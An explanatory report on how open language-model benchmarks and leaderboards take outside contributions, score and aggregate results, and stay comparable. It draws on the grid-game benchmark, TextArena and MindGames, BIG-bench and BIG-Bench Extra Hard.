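# Open benchmarks and public leaderboards for language models: how contributions are checked, combined and kept comparable

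## What outsiders can add to a benchmark, and how a score is produced

A benchmark is a standard set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, quote benchmark scores whenever they release a model, and customers, researchers and regulators rely on the same scores.

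In the older arrangement, one group ran the whole benchmark. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a test of English understanding, chose eight tasks, published the test questions and kept the answers private. Anyone could upload a model's predictions for scoring, at most twice a day and six times a month.

Many current benchmarks let outsiders do far more of the work. Outsiders may write the questions, supply the software, run the tests themselves and send in the results, or vote on which of two answers they prefer. A submission is anything an outsider sends in, and the maintainers are the people who decide what enters the benchmark and how it counts.

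### From prompt to rank

An item is one question or problem with its own score. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, has 198 items. The question and options stay fixed, but the instructions given to the model with them vary between test procedures. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public code libraries in *Why benchmarking is hard* and found four different set-ups for this test. One library's prompt ends with an invitation to think step by step, while another's includes only a request for a letter. The default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, was 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

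The harness is the software that sends the prompts, runs any tools, and records and scores the answers. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line. An agent's harness includes a scaffold, the code that gives the model access to its tools and returns the results.

The harness sends the prompt to whichever company hosts the model. Epoch AI ran the same open models through many hosts and found servers that refused requests under load, cut answers short, or never received the setting for how hard the model should reason. In that experiment, it counted failed requests as wrong answers, so an overloaded server lowered the score just as a weaker model would.

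The scorer is the rule or program that turns the model's output into a score. For GPQA-Diamond, a few lines of pattern-matching code find the letter the model chose and award 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests. On agent tasks, the scorer is usually called a verifier. Some benchmarks use a second language model as the scorer, and the choice of that model can also affect the score.

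Maintainers then combine the many scores into one, a step called aggregation. A task is a set of items, a game or a single long assignment that counts as a unit, and its score is usually a plain mean. The overall score is often a mean of those means. *SuperGLUE* weighted its eight tasks equally for lack of a fair way to choose other weights. Votes and games produce wins and losses instead of marks, so maintainers estimate each competitor's strength from these pairwise results, often with the Bradley–Terry model.

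Sorting the results gives the rank, but Moritz Hardt points out in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the models at the top. This can happen when a benchmark averages ranks or win rates, because each model's result then depends on which other models are in the table. It doesn't happen when a benchmark takes the mean of fixed scores.

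A score is also an estimate with sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for items marked right or wrong. A score s on n items has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the noise, is s ± 1.96 standard errors. A score of 77% on GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 3 points and an interval from about 71% to 83%. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the group rightly drew no conclusions from the differences.

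The formula fails on small tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that even at 100 items the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. One method they recommend is the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20.

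To compare two models that answered the same items, Miller advises subtracting their scores item by item. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the difference is usually less noisy than their separate confidence intervals suggest. The calculation requires instance-level data (the stored prompt, output and score for each item), so it can't be done from a leaderboard that publishes only averages.

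### Six kinds of submission

The largest contribution is a whole task, including its scorer. The maintainers or later users run the models on it. A careless contributor is most likely to get the scorer wrong, and professionals do too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about one in six of the whole set. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of those tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken"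 tests*. Such errors can happen without cheating, but a self-interested contributor could also design a task around the strengths of a favoured model, or train the model on the task before submitting it.

A single question is a smaller contribution and easier to check. The contributor writes the question and its answer, and the maintainers supply the harness and run the models. The answer may be wrong, the wording may allow two answers, or the question may come from a web page that every large model has already been trained on. If acceptance brings money or authorship, contributors also have a reason to send many questions quickly.

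Outsiders can instead submit a model or an agent and leave the testing to the maintainers. This is the fairest arrangement, because the maintainers test every submission with the same harness. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard worked this way, giving every model the same questions in the same order. But the maintainers have to pay for the computing, and a developer may forget to mention a setting that the model needs or may have trained the model on the test.

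Outsiders who submit results run and pay for the testing themselves. In the stricter form, they send raw outputs and the maintainers do the scoring. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) describes such a system: the answers stay private, the platform marks uploads automatically, and experts check the log files before a score appears in public. Every marked upload still reveals a little about the hidden answers, and someone who tries enough variants will eventually score well by chance. The organisers of *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, therefore limited repeat entries and kept a record of them all. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), a retrospective on a series of image-recognition contests, mentions signs that entrants got round such a limit by registering several accounts, but the organisers could not prove it and took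 no action.

In the looser form, the outsider sends only a finished score, and the maintainers take the items, settings and marking on trust. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most matched closely. But GPQA is a well-known test that anyone can rerun, and those developers have reputations to protect, so the result is weak evidence that scores from unknown submitters on obscure benchmarks are accurate.

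Some leaderboards score models by visitors' votes. The platform sends one prompt to two anonymous models, and the visitor picks the better answer. A careless voter rewards confident prose without checking the facts, and a voter with a stake in the result may recognise a favourite model by its style and vote for it. Developers can also inflate their rankings by entering many private variants and publishing only the best score. Sayed and Schuldt endorse a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many private variants each company can enter.

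Code is the least visible contribution, but a mistake in shared code affects everyone who uses it. Volunteers have rewritten more than 70 published benchmarks for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by the maintainers, describes the work. The contributor runs a leading model on the new version, and the result must fall within 5% of the published one. Mismatches are fairly common, because papers often omit settings such as temperature. To save money, contributors often test a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the items. This weakens the check, because a score near 70% on a sample of 100 items has a confidence interval of 9 points either way, so a sound rewrite can fail and a faulty one can pass. Some of the original code also has bugs, in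 which case a perfect match only shows that the volunteer copied them.

### When two scores can be compared

Two scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects the models and not the way someone tested them. This requires the same items, procedure, model version and scoring rule. Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, take a test of 20 items. Alder gets 14 right (70%) and Birch gets 13 (65%). Birch's score then stays on the leaderboard while something changes for Alder.

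| Condition broken | What changed | Alder's score | Lead over Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 14/20 = 70% | +5 points |
| Same items | The maintainers delete four faulty items, all of which Alder had failed | 14/16 = 87.5% | +22.5 points |
| Same procedure | A new limit on answer length cuts off three answers that had been right | 11/20 = 55% | −10 points |
| Same model version | The developer updates the model behind the name, and it gets two more items right | 16/20 = 80% | +15 points |
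| Same scoring rule | A stricter scorer wants a bare number and rejects "7 km" twice | 12/20 = 60% | −5 points |

Only the update improved Alder itself, and the leaderboard would list that gain under the wrong version. The original lead also means little, because it rests on one item and the Wilson interval for 14 out of 20 is 48% to 85%.

The items used in a test can change without anyone deciding to change them. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran tests from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University. For one test, the same recipe picked different examples because the data-processing software now put the rows in a different order. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble.

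The test procedure has the largest documented effects on scores. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, MMLU, because the harnesses differed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied only the memory and processor limits, keeping the same model, harness and set of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The score was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest, partly because crashes fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5% and partly because some solutions need a bigger machine. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points on such tests unless the configurations match.

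A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version, since a developer can update the system behind it. Even identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) behave differently from host to host. Tools can also calculate the same-named metric differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues computed it for Llama-2-7B with two common tools and got 5.47 and 8.79. The underlying prediction error was identical, but one tool divided it by the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the other by the number of words.

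Readers can seldom check any of this. Batzner and colleagues gathered published results in 31 formats and found that, on average, 23% of a format's records included the temperature setting. Of all the records, 98% had no information about where the model was run.

Two scores that meet all four conditions can still be misleading because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Hardt compares a contaminated model to a worse student who crammed for the exam, and proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test. Outsiders can do this with models whose weights are public, but not with most commercial models.

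### Why maintainers open a benchmark anyway

Benchmark maintainers accept outside contributions mostly because they cannot write good enough tests alone. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts estimated to cost about $2 million, and a mathematics benchmark of about 300 problems that took more than 60 mathematicians. Language coverage is a similar problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, and 44 were in English only. Running the tests is also expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a good reason to accept results that others have already paid for.

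A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best model by the standard error of that gap, and found that 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on their error formula, which uses the square root of the number of items to stop huge benchmarks from dominating, so 10,000 items count as 100. With the true number, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order barely changed. Their finding that larger tests saturate less also follows partly from this formula. Tests with hidden answers seemed to fare no better than public ones, although only four of the 60 were private. Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing benchmarks regularly. If hiding the answers does not keep a test useful,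 someone has to keep writing new items, and outside contributors can write some of them.

In return, the maintainers give up control. They have to review work from people they do not know, and if they accept results from outsiders, they no longer see the test being run. The alternative is a closed leaderboard like HELM, whose staff choose the models and run every test themselves. Sayed and Schuldt object that small laboratories may struggle to get noticed there.

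When maintainers renew a benchmark with a new batch of items, the scores already on the leaderboard are no longer comparable with new ones, because the models were not tested on the same items. The maintainers can rerun the old models, which costs money and is impossible for any model its company has withdrawn, or they can start a new table without the old scores.

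## Grid games and TextArena: adding games and submitting results

Games partly solve the problem of renewing a test, because a stronger opponent makes the same game harder without anyone having to write new questions. Outsiders can also contribute simply, by adding a game or a player. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) presents a game benchmark small enough to describe in full.

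The grid-game benchmark has three games. A player wins Tic-Tac-Toe by getting three symbols in a row on a 3 × 3 board, Connect Four by getting four in a row on a 6 × 7 board where discs drop to the lowest free space, and Gomoku by getting five in a row on a 15 × 15 board. The players were seven language models of the time and a program that moves at random. Each pair played ten matches, with each player moving first in five.

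The maintainers ran this schedule with three types of prompt. The list prompt gives the coordinates of the occupied squares, the illustration prompt shows the board in letters, and the image prompt includes a picture of it. Llama 3 70B could not read images, so it played no matches with the image prompt, which reduced the total from 2,520 matches to 2,310.

Apart from the board, the prompt is the same for every model and has eight parts:

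| Part | Content | Changes during a game? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules of the game | No |
| 2 | How to read the description of the board | No |
| 3 | The current board | Yes |
| 4 | The model's role, and a request for its next move | No |
| 5 | Answer format: a row and a column, without commentary | No |
| 6 | What makes a move invalid, and how many lead to disqualification | No |
| 7 | The previous invalid move and the reason for rejecting it | Appears only after an invalid move |
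| 8 | Invalid moves so far, and how many remain | Yes |

The ban on commentary in the fifth part probably affected the results. Most models of 2024 reasoned only in the text they wrote, so they had to choose a move without reasoning first. Topsakal and colleagues also left temperature and similar settings at each provider's defaults, and these defaults may have differed between models.

A move is invalid if it has the wrong format, lies off the board or lands on an occupied square. The software gives the reason and prompts the player again. It allows three invalid moves in a game of Tic-Tac-Toe, six in Connect Four and 15 in Gomoku, and disqualifies a player who exceeds the limit. Most invalid moves were attempts to take an occupied square, and no model moved off the board.

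### Sending in a game or a result

The software exports each match in four file formats. A JSON file (structured text that programs can read) holds every move, valid or not, along with the board as the model received it and the model's reply. The CSV file is a summary for spreadsheets, the TXT file shows the game in text characters, and the PNG files are pictures of the board after each move. The maintainers published all these files for the original matches, so anyone can replay those matches.

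To add a game, a contributor follows a step-by-step guide on the simulation page and builds on the existing code. Topsakal and colleagues suggest checkers and chess, but they give no criteria for accepting a game and describe no review.

To add a model, the contributor connects it to the software, runs the matches and sends a separate JSON file to the paper's first author. The file contains the contributor's email address, the date, the game, the prompt type, the date of the prompt's last revision and the names of the two models. It gives the total numbers of wins, draws, disqualifications and invalid moves, but does not record the individual moves.

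The paper describes no check on these files, and little could be checked from totals alone, because a mistyped or invented score would look like any other. Contributors could easily submit the full record too, since the software already produces it. The maintainers could then replay each game and confirm the winner, although they still couldn't prove which model had made the moves. Contributors could also choose weak opponents, because there is no required schedule.

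### What pooling hides

Visitors to the leaderboard can filter the results by game, prompt type and model, or pool them. Across the published Gomoku results, 11% of matches with list prompts ended in disqualification, compared with 80% of those with image prompts. A Gomoku ranking based on image prompts therefore mostly reflects which models could read the image.

The effect of the prompt also differs between models, and an average across prompt types would hide this. GPT-4 Turbo lost 53 of its 70 Connect Four matches by disqualification when letters represented the board. With images, at most 10 of its 60 matches ended that way, even though images were the hardest format overall.

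Moving first is another large advantage. With list prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 89% of its Tic-Tac-Toe matches when it moved first and 17% when it moved second. The original schedule balanced who moved first, but a submitted set of matches might not.

In the results matrix for Gomoku with list prompts, the random player's row shows 34 wins from 35 matches, although it won none. The cells evidently count wins by either player, even though the paper describes them as wins by the named model.

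The leaderboard also counts wins by disqualification separately from ordinary wins, which changes the order of the models. The table below uses the totals from the paper's snapshot of the leaderboard for matches in which the named model moved first, and adds the matches that ended with the opponent's disqualification.

| Model | Ordinary wins (rank) | Opponent disqualified | Both together (rank) |
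|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 185 (1) | 54 | 239 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 160 (2) | 64 | 224 (2) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 138 (3) | 33 | 171 (5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 137 (4) | 22 | 159 (6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 129 (5) | 44 | 173 (4) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 126 (6) | 56 | 182 (3) |

The change in counting alone moves Claude 3 Sonnet from sixth to third. Neither count is obviously correct, but the separate columns let readers choose between them. The first gives a model no credit for outlasting an opponent that fails to follow the rules, and the second treats that as equal to winning on the board.

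Disqualification can also distort measures of skill. Topsakal and colleagues counted how often each model overlooked a winning move or failed to block one. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to do well on this measure in Connect Four with the letter board, but it had made few valid moves, so it had few chances to miss anything. The maintainers therefore also divided the count by the number of valid moves.

### TextArena: open entry with a central referee

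Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *TextArena*, which has more than 57 text-based games, including chess, poker, negotiation and debate. They counted 74 games by the time of publication but marked about 20 as not fully implemented. Outsiders can contribute games, enter models or play against the models.

To enter a model, a contributor uses a short script and supplies a name, a description, an email address and a list of games. The agent runs on the contributor's own computer, while TextArena's server sends it the state of the game and receives its moves. This improves on emailed totals because the server referees the match and records the result. However, the server can't verify what produces the moves, which could come from a different model, a chess engine or a person.

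Guertler and colleagues place no formal restrictions on entries and ask only that researchers give different variants different names. By publication, they had evaluated 283 models, 64 hosted by the platform and 219 from other contributors.

All human players share one leaderboard entry, called "Humanity". Its rating describes the average visitor, weighted by how often each one plays. A chess master and a beginner count as the same competitor, so the rating can fall because more beginners are playing. A model rated above Humanity has therefore done better than the site's typical human player, which may be easy in chess and harder in a word game.

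The platform also estimates ten "soft skills", such as bluffing and spatial thinking. The maintainers tag each game with up to five skills and give each tag a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games tagged with that skill. Two models' bluffing scores can therefore be based on different games, and a newly tagged game can shift the score of every model that plays it. Kaggle Game Arena has a similar problem balancing the ten games in its single rating.

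### How TrueSkill turns results into ratings

TextArena rates players with TrueSkill, a system originally designed for matching players in competitive games. TrueSkill represents each player's skill with a mean μ, the best current estimate, and an uncertainty σ. New players start at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.3). Unlike Elo, TrueSkill handles teams and matches with more than two players, and Guertler and colleagues found that it reached a reliable estimate faster.

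For a match between two players without draws, the standard update begins with two quantities:

c² = 2β² + σ²(winner) + σ²(loser)

t = (μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / c

Here β is how much a player's performance varies from game to game, usually 25/6. The value t measures how expected the result was. The system then calculates v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. An unexpected result gives a large v. The winner's mean rises and the loser's mean falls by v × σ²/c, using each player's own σ. The system then reduces each player's variance σ² by multiplying it by 1 − (σ²/c²) × v(v + t).

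When two newcomers play each other, c is 13.2, t is 0 and v is 0.80. The winner's rating rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser's falls from 25 to 20.8, and the uncertainty of both ratings shrinks from 8.3 to 7.2.

Suppose a newcomer beats an established agent with a rating of 35 and an uncertainty of 1. The newcomer's rating rises to 35.2, with an uncertainty of 5.7. The established agent's rating drops by only 0.15, because one surprising loss is weak evidence against a long record. The newcomer now has the higher mean despite its much greater uncertainty, so ranking by means alone can mislead.

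TrueSkill takes only wins, losses and draws as input, so someone must first decide what counts as each. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had models set one another programming questions and tried two definitions. In the first, the model with the higher accuracy on a question won if the gap was at least 5 percentage points. In the second, each model passed or failed at a threshold of 55%, and two passes made a draw. The first definition separated the models more clearly because it kept more of the information in the scores.

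### MindGames: entry rules and invalid moves

A competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, gave this machinery a much harder test. Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, describe how 76 teams entered 944 agents in four TextArena games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields.
- A three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with repeated choices to cooperate or defect.
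- Codenames, in which two teams of two guess words from one-word clues.
- Secret Mafia, in which two hidden Mafia members try to outlast four villagers, some with special roles.

Secret Mafia had its own track, and the other three games shared a second track. Each track had an Efficient division for open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division for anything else.

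From July to October 2025, teams could enter, revise and re-enter agents on an open ladder. To qualify for the final, an agent had to play at least 15 games of Secret Mafia or 10 of each of the other games during the last two weeks. The organisers then froze the entries and reset the ratings. In the final, the minimum rose to 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of each of the other games. The organisers ran the Efficient agents themselves, while Unlimited teams connected theirs to the live server.

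The rules allowed training on the games. The team In2AI trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them and won both divisions of the three-game track, ahead of entries built on GPT-5. This impressive result is evidence of skill at these three games more than of general strategic ability.

The open ladder's matchmaking let some teams raise their ratings by repeatedly beating the weaker agents that the organisers had added to keep the queue moving. TrueSkill barely raises a rating after a fully expected win, so this presumably worked best against agents whose ratings overstated their strength. In the final, the organisers held their own agents' ratings fixed and matched teams mainly against each other.

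The four games also treated invalid actions very differently:

| Game | Response to an invalid action | Games in the final with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The software substitutes "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then a loss | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game immediately | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for a vote, then elimination; the software corrects invalid Doctor and Detective actions | 50.3% |

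The zero in the first row results mostly from the rule. An agent that produced gibberish in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have been counted as cooperative. Kaggle Game Arena's retry rules for chess raise the same issue.

Even a fairly clean game can produce a meaningless win rate. In the Efficient division of Colonel Blotto, the team Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games. Judging by the error counts of the five finalists, 71 of those forfeits were against an agent from the team Corleone. Corleone's agent won about 73 of its 183 games, but only about two of the 112 that were played to the end. TrueSkill handled this reasonably well, ranking Corleone fourth of five, far behind the third-placed agent.

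Errors were a much bigger problem in Secret Mafia. The Efficient winner, from the team RLGaming, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them. Games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. A few agents made many of the errors, including one that made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking mainly rewarded agents for surviving other agents' mistakes. They suggest reading any such leaderboard this way when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game is less than half as long as a normal one.

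### Roles, pools and a frozen set of opponents

In Secret Mafia, agents consistently won more often as Mafia than in the other roles. In RLGaming's tests, for example, the final version of its Unlimited agent won around 90% of games as Mafia and 60% on the village side. No role had a comparable advantage in Codenames.

An agent that plays 50 games should be Mafia in about 17 of them, but any number from 10 to 23 would be within normal chance variation. With RLGaming's win rates, that variation could move the overall win rate by about 4 percentage points in either direction. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a separate win rate for each role.

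Ratings earned against different pools of opponents are not comparable either. In Secret Mafia, the best Efficient agent had a rating of 27.2 and won 73% of its games, while the best Unlimited agent had a rating of 13.9 and won 83%. The two agents played in different pools, so the higher rating doesn't show that the smaller model was better.

Ratings based on few games are also unreliable. In the Unlimited division of Codenames, the agent with the highest mean, 31.4, had played only one game, and its uncertainty was 6.7. Another agent had played 75 games and had a mean of 30.4 with an uncertainty of 1.4. The final ranking required at least 30 games, which correctly excluded the first agent.

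Wang and colleagues released MG-Ref, a frozen set of opponents, so that results from agents tested months apart can be compared. It contains three strong Efficient agents for the three-game track and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 scheduled games, with balanced seats and opponents, and only its own rating changes.

The estimates are still rough. With 30 games of Colonel Blotto, the 95% confidence interval for a win rate near one half is plus or minus 18 percentage points. Freezing the opponents also creates a ceiling, because MG-Ref can't separate two new agents that both beat every reference opponent every time. Guertler and colleagues had claimed the lack of a ceiling in relative rankings as an advantage of games.

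### Which projects are still active

The grid-game benchmark appears to have stalled. Topsakal and colleagues repeated their call for games and results in December 2024 in the journal version of their paper, *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models (LLMs) Through Grid-Based Game Competitions*. In September 2025 the project's page, *LLM Game Benchmark*, still included a call for submissions but listed only the original seven models.

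TextArena has grown to more than 100 games, according to Wang and colleagues. Its software releases have slowed, and in May 2026 the latest version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dated from 16 October 2025. MindGames has the most recent work of the three. Its 2026 release includes MG-Ref, a starter kit and the records of 29,571 games, with each player's observations and actions turn by turn.

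## BIG-bench and CALAMITA: tasks written by many research groups

Games only test abilities that someone can turn into a contest. BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, aimed for much wider coverage by asking researchers in any field to write tasks. It grew out of the 2021 *Workshop on Enormous Language Models* at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop invited participants to send tasks instead of papers. Teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the tasks on their best models, so a linguist without a computing budget could take part.

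Srivastava and colleagues published the results in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). By then the benchmark had 204 tasks from 444 authors at 132 institutions, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). The author count changed slightly between versions of the paper. In one task the model looks for a chess move that wins immediately. In others it names a film from a row of emojis or plays a part in a mock trial.

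### How a task got in

Contributors submitted their tasks as pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a public project that anyone can read and comment on, and that the maintainers accept or reject. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook by university students, mentions ten review criteria, including a written justification of why the ability matters. A newsletter report, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, gives three more: the task should make sense to people, current models should not have solved it, and memorising the internet should not be enough to solve it.

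Reviewers can judge the justification by reading it, but the rule about memorising is much harder to apply because they can't see what a model was trained on. The maintainers also accepted small tasks, which let experts write every item themselves instead of hiring people to label thousands. Scores on small tasks are noisier, however.

Tasks came in two formats. A data-file task is a JSON file that lists inputs and expected outputs, and the harness compares the model's answers with the expected outputs. A program task is Python code that prompts the model directly and can do so many times, as a game or a conversation requires. Programs allow more interesting tasks, but reviewers have to check the code for bugs as well as the answers for mistakes.

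Because everything was public, the answers could easily end up in training data. The maintainers therefore put a canary string in the task files, a long random identifier that should occur nowhere else. Developers can remove every document containing the string before training, and anyone can later test whether a model can reproduce it. The method relies on developers' cooperation and misses any copy of the questions posted without the string. Parts of BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data by accident, as OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its reported results.

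Contributors earned co-authorship of the paper when their task was accepted. This reward was easy for the maintainers to offer and appealed to academics, who were best placed to write specialised tasks. But once contributors had earned it, it gave them little reason to maintain their tasks in later years.

### Rescaling against chance

A raw accuracy of 40% is poor on a test with two options per question and respectable on one with ten. BIG-bench therefore rescales each task's preferred metric, the one measure chosen to represent that task:

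rescaled score = (raw − chance) / (maximum − chance) × 100

On a four-choice task, guessing gets 25%. A model with 40% raw accuracy scores (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) × 100 = 20, so it has covered a fifth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The same raw accuracy gives very different results on other kinds of task:

| Answer format | Score from guessing | 40% raw accuracy becomes |
|---|---|---|
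| Two options | 50% | −20 |
| Four options | 25% | 20 |
| Ten options | 10% | 33 |
| Free text | about 0% | 40 |

The top of the scale, 100, is less clearly defined than the bottom. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as an upper bound on the task's score, while *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which used 21 of the tasks, takes it to mean the level of human experts. If experts get 80% on the four-choice task, the model's 40% becomes 27 under the second definition instead of 20, and a model better than the experts would score above 100.

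Small differences in the formula also affect comparisons between papers. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind subtracted the chance level from its Gopher model's accuracy on 62 BIG-bench tasks but did not divide by the distance between chance and a perfect score. The example model would score 15 on that scale. Hugging Face's leaderboards later used the full formula.

### What an equal-weight average assumes

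A plain average of 204 rescaled scores gives each task a weight of about 0.5%, so naming films from emojis counts as much as writing computer code. A subject's weight depends on how many tasks contributors submitted about it, so ten arithmetic tasks would outweigh one medical task ten to one. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, warn that tasks from the research community may not reflect what people use models for.

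Weighting tasks equally also gives questions in small tasks more weight than questions in large ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a BIG-bench task about penguins in a table has 146 questions, while one about tracking shuffled objects has 750. Before rescaling, each penguin question therefore counts about five times as much as each question about shuffled objects.

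Rescaling also makes the weight of each question depend on the number of possible answers. Two of the listed tasks, Navigate and Object Counting, have 250 questions each, but Navigate has two possible answers and Object Counting has 19. One more correct answer adds 0.8 points to the rescaled Navigate score and 0.42 points to the rescaled Object Counting score. Rescaling increases the noise in the same proportion, so at 70% raw accuracy, the standard error for Navigate rises from 2.9 points to 5.8.

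Many tasks also contain subtasks, so an overall score can average over either tasks or subtasks. The 134 tasks that Ye and colleagues kept after filtering contained 313 subtasks. Averaging over subtasks would give a contributor who split a task into ten parts ten times the influence of one who didn't. An equal-weight average still has some use, but a lead of a point or two on it means very little.

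### Smaller selections: Lite and Hard

Running all 204 tasks on every new model took a lot of computation, so the maintainers offered BIG-bench Lite, a subset of 24 data-file tasks. They meant it to be representative, but Ye and colleagues could not find an explanation of how the maintainers chose the tasks.

BIG-bench Hard had a different purpose. The best models already beat the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), and Suzgun and colleagues wanted the tasks that were still difficult. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists what they excluded:

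- tasks with more than three subtasks
- tasks with fewer than 103 examples
- tasks without a human baseline
- tasks scored by anything other than multiple choice or exact match
- tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater

This left 23 tasks. Most of the rules are about convenience, and only the last one selects for difficulty. The other rules could exclude a hard task because its author had written only 90 examples or used an unusual metric.

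The maintainers published results for each task, so anyone could compare a new model with an old one on Lite or Hard by averaging the old model's scores on the same tasks, such as the 23 in Hard. But the original results came from models that answered directly, and Hard became popular as a test of models that reason step by step first. A higher score could therefore come from the prompt alone. The selection of tasks also slightly favors new models. Some tasks will have qualified because the best old model scored low on them by chance, so a new model of equal ability would tend to score higher.

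A score on a selection is also a doubtful guide to the whole benchmark. Ye and colleagues trained a program to predict a model family's results on the remaining tasks from its results on a few. Sets of 16 subtasks picked at random worked about as well as Hard, which they counted as 24 subtasks, and so did a set of eight found by a search. In one comparison, the results predicted from Hard put a 2-billion-parameter Google model ahead of GPT-3 Large, with wins on 20% of subtasks against 10% and ties on the rest. In the actual results, GPT-3 Large was ahead, with 30% against 14%. Nobody designed Hard to stand in for the whole benchmark, but this comparison shows that calling a Hard score a "BIG-bench score" can be misleading.

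### Extra Hard and the harmonic mean

By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped including it in their reports. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar ability. The team wrote some of the new tasks and adapted others from published datasets. Each task has 200 questions, except for one with 120. Unlike BIG-bench, the new benchmark was built by a single team, mostly at Google, with no open call for tasks.

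The team made each task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. For example, the old Boolean Expressions task asked for the value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". One of the models could still solve longer expressions by writing a line of Python to evaluate them, so the team replaced some of the "True" and "False" values with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

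Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that this method shapes the benchmark around the weaknesses of the two Gemini models, and that comparing those two with other models may be unfair. Earlier scores do not carry over either, because all the tasks are new.

They also changed the aggregation. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which punishes a very low result on any task. Because a single zero would reduce an ordinary harmonic mean to zero, they add 1 to every task's accuracy first:

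score = 23 / (1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(a₂₃ + 1))

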